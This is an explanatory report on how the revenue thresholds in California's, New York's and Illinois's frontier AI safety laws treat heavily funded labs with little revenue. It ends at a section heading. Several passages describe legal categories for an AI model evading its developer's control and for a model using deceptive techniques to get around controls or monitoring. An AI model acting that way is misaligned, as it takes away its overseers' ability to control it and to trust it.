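# How size tests based on revenue, staff and valuation classify frontier AI labs that earn little or nothing

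## What is a firm-size test, and how can it go wrong?

A firm-size test is a legal rule that determines a company's duties by comparing one measure of its size, such as annual revenue or number of employees, with a fixed threshold. Such tests are common in labor, banking and competition law, and lawmakers have recently begun to apply them to companies that build the most advanced AI systems. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on catastrophic AI risk that impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

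Revenue is a reasonable guide to the size of most companies, but a poor one for a handful of AI labs that have raised billions of dollars from investors before selling much or anything. These include Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Such a lab can spend as much as a large company on chips and researchers while its sales are as low as a new startup's. Whether a revenue test puts it in the wrong class depends on what the test is for.

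### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, but the legal meaning is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the earliest of the three state laws, defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learns from a broad data set and that developers can adapt to many tasks. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained or begun to train a frontier model, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it.

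These operations are the model's training compute, meaning all the arithmetic that computers perform while the model learns from its data. Engineers usually measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a total that is easy to confuse with the speeds chip makers advertise. In a worked example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26. Developers reach that total by running tens of thousands of chips for months. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Even with every chip at its full rated speed, that would come to between 6 and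 7 × 10^25 operations, short of 10^26.

Regulators adopted this measure because more training compute generally yields a more capable model, although the relationship is loose and changes as training methods improve. A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Training compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and leaving out salaries and all computing beyond the main run. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the cost above $100 million. At either price, a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts university groups and ordinary start-ups without mentioning their size. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers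 who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI, listed this automatic exemption as one advantage of a compute threshold.

The number 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and which is no longer in force. The order used it as a stopgap, requiring companies to report on models above that threshold until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. California legislators used the same number in Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and again in the law he signed a year later. New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

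California's total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust an existing model. Heim and Koessler had advised counting the original run alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent when they wrote.

When the executive order came out, no known model had been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler still knew of no developer that had officially reported crossing that threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok-3 as the first model to cross it. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok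 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Toner and Fist separate two senses of "frontier": models at or beyond the cutting edge, and models above some level of risk. A fixed threshold in a statute starts out closer to the first sense and comes to fit the second better over time. In 2023, no model was known to have crossed the threshold. As more models cross it, more of them will be behind the best ones, and the argument for regulating those has to rest on the harm they could do.

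### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

California's legislators defined that harm rather exactly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

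- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count harm from information that the public could already find elsewhere in much the same form, or harm from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share value alone would not qualify either, because the law does not treat it as property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and rule on shares. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the Illinois version as "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois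 law and New York's amended one both take effect on January 1, 2027.

The definition is narrow enough to exclude biased hiring software. It also excludes a fault that injures ten people in each of a hundred separate accidents, because it counts injuries per incident. But it covers a wide range of a developer's activities, including the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the harm can occur without a sale. Thieves could copy a model from the servers of a lab that has never had a customer, or the lab could lose control of a model that only its own staff use.

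### Thresholds and proxies

Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice in the month of his veto. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on which companies an AI law should cover. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare some quantity with a set value and give more scrutiny to whoever is above it. In a size test, the quantity describes the firm. Other thresholds use what a model cost to build, what it can do, or how many people depend on it. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of people, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

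The state AI laws apply two thresholds. The first is training compute, which determines who is a frontier developer. The second is revenue, which determines who is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York law both use these thresholds.

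Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are blunt. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold sorts developers into two classes, so one with $499 million in revenue can be classified differently from one with $501 million. The number in the rule is also usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one officials cannot measure. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with how well a model predicts data, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it mainly as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

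Revenue can stand in for risk only through a similar chain of assumptions. Sales suggest how much money a firm has, and money buys the chips and researchers that produce capability. The first assumption fails for a pre-revenue lab because its money came from investors, but the others may still hold.

People also adjust their behavior to whatever a rule measures. Toner and Fist mention the American requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which led many people and businesses to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI lab seems unlikely to turn away customers just to stay below $500 million in revenue, but it might put off selling for other reasons, with the same effect on its legal class.

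### Two purposes and two kinds of error

Legislators use size tests both to spare small firms duties they may struggle to bear and to identify firms large enough to harm others. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of each. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, because regulators regard them as important to the financial system.

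A size test can miss firms that the rule is meant to cover (false negatives) or catch firms that it is not meant to cover (false positives). Lawyers tend to call the rule underinclusive in the first case and overinclusive in the second. Bommasani and colleagues warn of both errors in AI. Small entities can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a general measure of company size may miss them. The same measure may catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. They advise starting from the rule's purpose and choosing a threshold to fit it.

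Both jobs lead to the same classification for a large bank, which can do great damage and can afford lawyers. They lead to different classifications for an AI lab with no sales and $3 billion in the bank. A $500 million revenue threshold classes this lab as small, although it could pay the computing bill for a 10^26 training run thirty or forty times over, on the cost estimates above.

If the threshold exists to spare firms that cannot afford compliance, the lab is a false negative, because it is hard to see how the cost of writing and following a safety plan would trouble a company with $3 billion. But legislators may instead have wanted to give young companies room to grow, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that an exemption based on revenue or headcount can suit that aim. In that case the lab may be just the sort of firm legislators meant to exempt, and it would be classified correctly.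 If the threshold is meant to single out dangerous work, the classification depends on what the lab has done with its money. The lab is a false negative if it has spent part of the money on a model able to help build a biological weapon, but not yet if it is still hiring and has trained no model.

California's legislators did not clearly choose between these purposes. They wrote in the law's findings that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That phrase describes companies that are both small and behind, so it gives little guidance about a pre-revenue lab that has trained a leading model, which is small by revenue but not behind. The legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may be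 needed then.

How a law combines its conditions also affects whether it is more prone to false positives or false negatives. The Institute for Law & AI paper compares two versions of Senate Bill 1047 that differ in this way. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many, which protected against false negatives as training became more efficient. The final version covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million, which protected against false positives as computing became cheaper.

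Under the current state laws, the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The revenue threshold can therefore exempt firms from those duties, but it cannot add a firm that falls below the compute threshold. Some of these exemptions may be right, such as one for a small lab that spent most of its money on a single large training run. But any error the revenue threshold adds must be a false negative, in which a frontier developer avoids the heavier duties because its revenue is low, even though its work or resources would justify them.

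## Which AI labs have billions of dollars and little or no revenue?

A revenue threshold can wrongly exempt a lab only if the lab has a lot of money and sells little. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all seem to fit this description in late 2026, though they have become less alike over the year. Safe Superintelligence has never sold anything. Thinking Machines sells a service for customizing models, and Reflection released its first model for free in October.

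### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. Gross left a year later. Sutskever announced that the lab had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to the venture capital firm Radical Ventures. He means an AI that can do everything people can do without threatening them. The company keeps its research secret. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, SSI has no revenue and does not plan to sell AI products soon.

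SSI had ten employees in September 2024, when it raised its first $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese news summary, lists both rounds and names Google's parent company Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia among the investors in the second. On July 27, 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a further investment, which they called substantial without giving a figure. 智东西 reports that Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion. SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

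These rounds add up to about $8 billion, the total that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also uses. PitchBook, a database of private companies, put SSI's total fundraising at $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would mean about $12 billion after it. Yet *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, still gave $7 billion a month after the deal. SSI may have raised money that it never announced, or PitchBook may have counted part of Nvidia's investment early. Outsiders cannot easily check, because private American companies do not generally have to publish accounts.

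SSI's staff has stayed very small, with 33 people on LinkedIn listing it as their employer in July 2026. LinkedIn is a rough guide to headcount, but the lower funding total of $8 billion works out to more than $200 million for each of them.

SSI may soon stop being a pre-revenue lab. Globes reported in late August that the company could be about to unveil its first product. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026), in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, describes a system that would overcome the limited memory of current models and adapt to each user in real time. Even if SSI launched it before the end of the year, its 2026 sales could hardly be large.

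### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer. That July the company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. It was the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares) on record at the time, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round*.

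The $2 billion is a minimum. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" in it, but neither company gave the amount or the share price. The lab also said that Nvidia would help it install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of AI systems, and it listed training frontier models as one use for them.

Thinking Machines began selling Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune existing models for particular jobs, before it had a model of its own. In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the lab was concentrating on customization and was not trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. In the last phase of Inkling's training, the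 lab had used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. It was already training more powerful successors.

Thinking Machines is therefore no longer pre-revenue. It is probably low-revenue, although it has not disclosed what Tinker earns. FutureSearch's median forecast is that by the end of 2027 the lab will be earning revenue at a rate of $360 million a year. That is weak evidence about 2026, but it suggests that current sales are well below $500 million.

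The lab's valuation is easy to get wrong because journalists have written more about a round it was still negotiating than about those it had completed. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was negotiating to sell at least $1 billion in new shares at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with the venture firm Accel likely to lead. In early September, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, repeated a larger figure for the raise from the same outlet, $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. Two months later, Стаценко's Russian business report, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, still described the company as preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation.

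FutureSearch gave a round at $50 billion only a 24 percent chance of closing before July 2027. Until a deal closes, $12 billion is the company's last valuation from a completed round, although Nvidia may well have paid a higher price in March. Стаценко also reported that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. The company's total headcount is unclear.

### Reflection AI

Reflection AI is the oldest of these labs and has the most employees of those whose headcount is known. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, researchers from Google DeepMind, founded it in March 2024 and spent the first year building coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. They later turned to open-weight models, hoping to offer an American alternative to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

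FutureSearch lists three steps in its funding:

- In March 2025, Reflection disclosed $130 million from its first two rounds, at a valuation of about $545 million.
- In October 2025, it raised $2 billion at $8 billion, with Nvidia among the investors.
- In March 2026, it raised roughly $2.5 billion at $25 billion.

That makes about $4.6 billion. The March round attracted so little coverage that, according to FutureSearch, Wikipedia still listed the October round as the latest. Forlini (2026) notes in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that Laskin confirmed the $25 billion valuation on CNBC in April. FutureSearch treats that figure as "pre-money", meaning that it excludes the new money. Reflection would be worth about $27.5 billion with the new money included ("post-money"), which is how Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation is measured.

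Reflection grew from roughly 60 people in the fall of 2025 to about 230 by July 2026. When Heath (2026) interviewed Antonoglou for *Inside Reflection* early in 2026, Antonoglou hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" by the end of the year. But Reflection still hadn't released a model by August, and FutureSearch's median forecast for the flagship's release was January 2027.

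Reflection beat that forecast, previewing its first model, Beam, on October 5 and releasing the weights on October 16. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company trained Beam over two months on several thousand high-end chips. But Beam fell short of Antonoglou's hope. It scored 30 on an index of model capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind the leader. The Information had reported that a larger version would follow in early 2027, so Beam may not be the model he had in mind.

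Releasing Beam has not yet given Reflection an obvious source of income. Beam's license lets anyone use the weights commercially for free. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) found that Reflection's hosted version was free during a public test and that the company had not decided on a price. Other companies that host Beam set their own prices. Reflection also has agreements to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, a sales arrangement with Dell, and a plan for a large data center in South Korea. FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda with no price attached.

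Reflection may earn something from its earlier coding work or from an unannounced contract, but nothing public points to substantial sales. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. Reflection spends about $150 million a month on computing power from a single supplier, so a year of revenue at the median would cover about 12 days of that spending.

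On October 10 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, which already has an $800 million stake in Reflection, was in talks to invest more or buy the company outright. The talks were at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a third option, an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on Reflection's staff and technology without formally buying the company and so avoid a long review by regulators.

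The table describes the labs as of early December 2026. "Company" marks what a lab or its executives have stated, "reported" marks figures from journalists, analysts or databases, and "unknown" marks what none of these sources has made public.

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 (company) | February 2025 (reported) | March 2024 (reported) |
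| Capital raised | About $8 billion; one count implies $12 billion (reported) | At least $2 billion (reported), plus an unknown sum from Nvidia | About $4.6 billion (reported) |
| Latest valuation from a completed round | $32 billion, April 2025 (reported); price in the July 2026 Nvidia deal unknown | $12 billion, July 2025 (reported); price in the March 2026 Nvidia deal unknown | $25 billion, March 2026 (company); pre-money (reported) |
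| Unfinished talks | Unknown | Up to $6 billion at $40 billion or more (reported) | More investment from Nvidia, or a sale to it (reported) |
| Staff | 33 on LinkedIn, July 2026 (reported) | Unknown; a third of the team gone by November 2026 (reported) | About 230, July 2026 (reported) |
| Revenue | None as of July 2026 (reported) | Sales from Tinker; amount unknown | Unknown, probably very little |
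| Products and models | None as of August 2026 (reported) | Tinker, a paid service; Inkling, July 2026 (company) | Beam, October 2026; free at launch (company) |
| Stated aim | A safe superintelligence (company) | Powerful AI that people can customize (company) | Open models at the frontier (company) |

### Newer labs

Investors and analysts now call such companies "neolabs". Radical Ventures defines a neolab as a startup that focuses on long-term technical breakthroughs, while FutureSearch uses the word for startups that have raised billions hoping to compete with the leading labs. Several more neolabs became prominent in 2026.

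Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, names the venture firms Index and Lux as the lead investors. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, reports that the company has a couple dozen staff, no product and no customers. The company aims to find ways to train AI with less data and computing power.

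Discovery Loop, an even newer lab, aims to speed up scientific progress with AI. Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, founded it with other senior people from Google. In December the Financial Times reported that it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news digest, adds that Radical Ventures led the round and that the company has hired 43 people.

FutureSearch also counts AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence as neolabs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI in the belief that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the wrong route to general intelligence. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, runs Ineffable. FutureSearch groups Ineffable with SSI among the "more mysterious" labs.

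These labs differ in how likely they are to train what the state laws call a frontier model. Thinking Machines and Reflection build the familiar kind of general-purpose model and say they are aiming for the frontier. SSI is at least as ambitious, but it has not revealed what sort of system it is building. AMI rejects language models, but that alone would not put it outside California's law, because the law's definition of a frontier model does not mention language.

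If Flapping Airplanes' research succeeds, it could build a very capable general-purpose model with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the state laws would then not cover the company, whatever its revenue. Discovery Loop has said more about how it would use AI than about the type of model involved. It might train a large general model for scientific work or adapt models that other companies have built. Too little is public about Ineffable to classify it.

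Many other startups raise sums on this scale. AlleyWatch's *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) covers deals from $200 million to $10 billion, for companies working on space and fusion power as well as AI. Having a lot of capital and little revenue therefore doesn't by itself show that a company is training a frontier model.

### How a lab raises billions before it has sales

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. Its valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. Thinking Machines' seed investors paid $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, which included their investment, so they bought about a sixth of the company.

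Investors can work out a reasonable price for an established business from its sales and profits, but when a lab has no sales, they mostly judge the founders and the research plan. According to Radical Ventures, investors in SSI, which reached a $32 billion valuation without a public roadmap, cared more about its team and what it was pursuing than about anything it had demonstrated. Radical has an interest in making this approach look sensible, since it led Discovery Loop's round, but the prices are hard to explain in any other way.

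A made-up example shows how such a price can make sense to an investor. Suppose a fund thinks a lab has a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and will otherwise fail completely. The lab is then worth $50 billion to the fund on average, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares that later investors will receive, so a price of $32 billion looks cheap. The calculation does not include current revenue. It depends almost entirely on the 5 percent, which is a guess based largely on the founders' reputations.

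Some observers doubt that the guess is a good one. In *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?*, Palazzolo wondered in early 2025 why investors kept funding model makers with no product or revenue when cheap models from DeepSeek and others were already threatening the profits of companies that had products to sell. FutureSearch explains investment in neolabs as a bet that language models will stop improving, which would give a small team with a new idea time to catch up. It considers this a bad bet because earlier predictions of a plateau have failed. The explanation fits AMI, and perhaps SSI, better than it fits Reflection, which trains language models itself and competes mainly on openness and cost.

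Chip makers and cloud companies have another reason to invest, because the lab will spend much of the money on computing power. Nvidia has put money into SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection, and all three use its chips or plan to. Alphabet also bought shares in SSI in 2025, when Google supplied most of the lab's chips. Part of the investment returns to the investor as sales, and the investor keeps its shares. Nvidia also got a rare look at SSI's secret research before it committed to investing.

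Some investment deals make fundraising totals harder to interpret. A lab that receives $1 billion from a chip maker but has agreed to spend most of it on that company's chips has less freedom than a lab with $1 billion in unrestricted cash. An investor may also pay partly in credits for computing time. FutureSearch lowered its forecasts of how much the neolabs will raise because credits without a stated price may never appear in the totals.

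Labs also have less cash than they have raised, because they spend it fast. Reflection's computing contract with SpaceX costs $150 million a month, which alone would use up the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised in about two and a half years. That contract and a smaller one with the cloud company Nebius are together worth $7.3 billion, well above the company's total funding. Reflection could make such a commitment partly because either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. To keep the SpaceX contract running for its full term, Reflection will need either another large funding round or substantial sales.

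## How do revenue thresholds in state AI safety laws treat these labs?

None of the three labs is likely to count as a large frontier developer in 2026 or 2027. Safe Superintelligence has sold nothing, and Thinking Machines and Reflection probably earn far less than $500 million a year. The state laws place some lighter duties on smaller developers, but only once they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

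It is unclear whether any of the three labs has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Reflection trained Beam for two months on several thousand chips. If it used 5,000 chips and each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a good rate for recent hardware, 60 days of training would take about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. SSI keeps its training runs secret. Thinking Machines and Reflection both plan more powerful models, so either could cross the threshold soon.

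State officials might not find out if one of these labs passed 10^26 operations, because the laws do not require developers to announce it. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered developers, but only large developers have to register.

### Duties above and below $500 million

Lawyers usually call the three laws SB 53 (California), the RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois). New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, so one table can cover all three. The table follows the enacted texts, which are available from the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

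| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year (in Illinois from 2028) |
| Transparency report on releasing a model | Seven basic facts | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risk from internal use | No regular report | Confidential summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
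| Independent audit | None | Every year in Illinois, from 2028; none in California or New York |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Same |
| Misleading statements | None allowed about catastrophic risk | None allowed about catastrophic risk or the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of rights, in California and Illinois; no rules in New York | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel in California and Illinois |
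| Registration | None | Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs in New York and Illinois |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

The most important exemption for smaller developers is from the safety framework. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does about models that are, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. It must then follow the framework, and the state can seek penalties if it doesn't. A smaller developer must not mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk, but if it voluntarily publishes a safety plan, the laws do not stop it from abandoning that plan.

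Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report. Their report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies would announce nearly all of this anyway.

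As the last row of the table shows, all three laws authorize civil penalties for failing to report an incident or publish a required document, but only against large frontier developers. This weakens the requirements in the rows above, because a smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law without facing a penalty under it. An attorney general might try to use another statute, such as a general law against unfair business practices.

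New York and Illinois also have a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model", which looks like a drafting error. Since only large frontier developers have to file the statement, the penalty probably applies only to them.

California's whistleblower protection is easier to enforce against a small lab because employees can sue the lab themselves. If an employee shows that protected disclosures contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not these provisions on lawsuits.

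The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. At a company of SSI's size, that might be a few people or none. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies to companies of any size.

New York could require more of smaller developers without passing another law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and the law does not limit these to large developers. But the attorney general could still seek civil penalties only from large developers.

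### A lab that releases nothing

A lab that uses its models only internally does not have to publish a transparency report. This duty applies only when a developer deploys a frontier model, which in all three laws means letting a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. A lab's own staff are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so they could use a frontier model in research for years without the lab deploying it.

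Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment either, and Illinois also exempts access mainly for research. A trial for selected testers would therefore usually not count as deployment. A prospective investor trying out a model before buying shares is a less clear case, though the lab could argue that this was an evaluation.

Giving away a model's weights counts as deploying it, just as selling access does. If Reflection trains a successor to Beam with more than 10^26 operations and releases it for free, it will have to disclose the seven basic facts even if it has no revenue.

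A lab with an unreleased frontier model must still report critical safety incidents, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. But theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab whose best model was stolen would not have to report the theft as such an incident if no one had yet been hurt.

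A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. But a lab can only report deception it detects, and these laws don't require smaller developers to look for it. Even for large developers, Gluck finds no explicit requirement to run particular tests.

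The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are the only regular reports that cover unreleased models. They exist because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a July draft of the bill. But a lab that has no sales because it does all its work before deployment does not have to send them.

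New York's RAISE Act may not apply to such a lab, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. A model with customers across the country will almost certainly meet that condition, but one that a lab trains and uses entirely in California will not.

### How the revenue threshold entered the laws

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. It gave the same duties to every developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The draft included a finding that this threshold "captures only highly resourced developers", who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The enacted law does not include that finding.

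On July 16, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million, to spare smaller startups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the figure to a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Because the draft regulated only developers that met both conditions, a lab with no revenue would have been exempt regardless of what models it had trained.

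Legislators rewrote the bill again in early September, narrowing it to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a September 11 hearing. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, instead of having to publish the assessments.

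The same rewrite created the light set of duties for frontier developers with less revenue. A pre-revenue lab would have had the full set of duties in early July and none after the July amendments, but the final law gave it the light set. The September changes were better for a developer earning between $100 million and $500 million, which moved from the full set to the light one.

In a passage on the annual review of its definitions, the enacted law also describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced frontier developers", a clue to whom legislators had in mind. A lab with little revenue but several billion dollars from investors fits that description, though it does not meet the revenue test.

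New York's first test could have covered a lab with little or no revenue because it was based on spending on computing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The bill counted only the final training run of each model, priced at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training began.

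Under that test, it did not matter whether the money came from customers or investors. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that rate, a lab would have passed $100 million with one training run of about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A lab that had just crossed the 10^26 threshold might not have been covered, because the bill also required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in computing.

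The June bill also defined deployment more broadly, to include a developer's own use of a frontier model for anything other than training, developing or evaluating it. A lab would have had to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy before using an unreleased model in this way. Unlike the amended law, the bill also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

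An earlier draft of the RAISE Act would have applied to labs even sooner. A reader's comment on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes a provision covering anyone who "sets out to train" a model that, once trained, would make them a large developer. Legislators removed that provision before the June vote. They also removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

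Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. DLA Piper (2025) noted reports at the time that a revenue threshold would replace the compute costs. LegiPlex (2026), a legislative tracking service, dates the resulting amendment to March 27, 2026.

Lawyers disagree about whether New York's amended RAISE Act kept the $100 million compute-cost condition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says revenue replaced it in the definition of a large developer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says New York still requires more than $100 million in compute costs for a frontier model. A National Law Review article published before the amendment passed predicted that New York would use both figures.

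The statute supports Morrison Foerster's reading. The amendment replaces the whole earlier article with one that defines a frontier model by computing operations alone and a large frontier developer by revenue alone. Levi and colleagues seem to have worked from the repealed text, because they also give New York's threshold for deaths and injuries as 100 people, while the amended law sets it at 50. Keeping the cost condition would not have brought pre-revenue labs under the law. Developers would have had to meet it as well as the revenue test, so it could only have exempted more of them.

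Illinois adopted the $500 million threshold when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law also requires the annual audit that California had dropped, but again only for large frontier developers.

### The delay built into the calendar year

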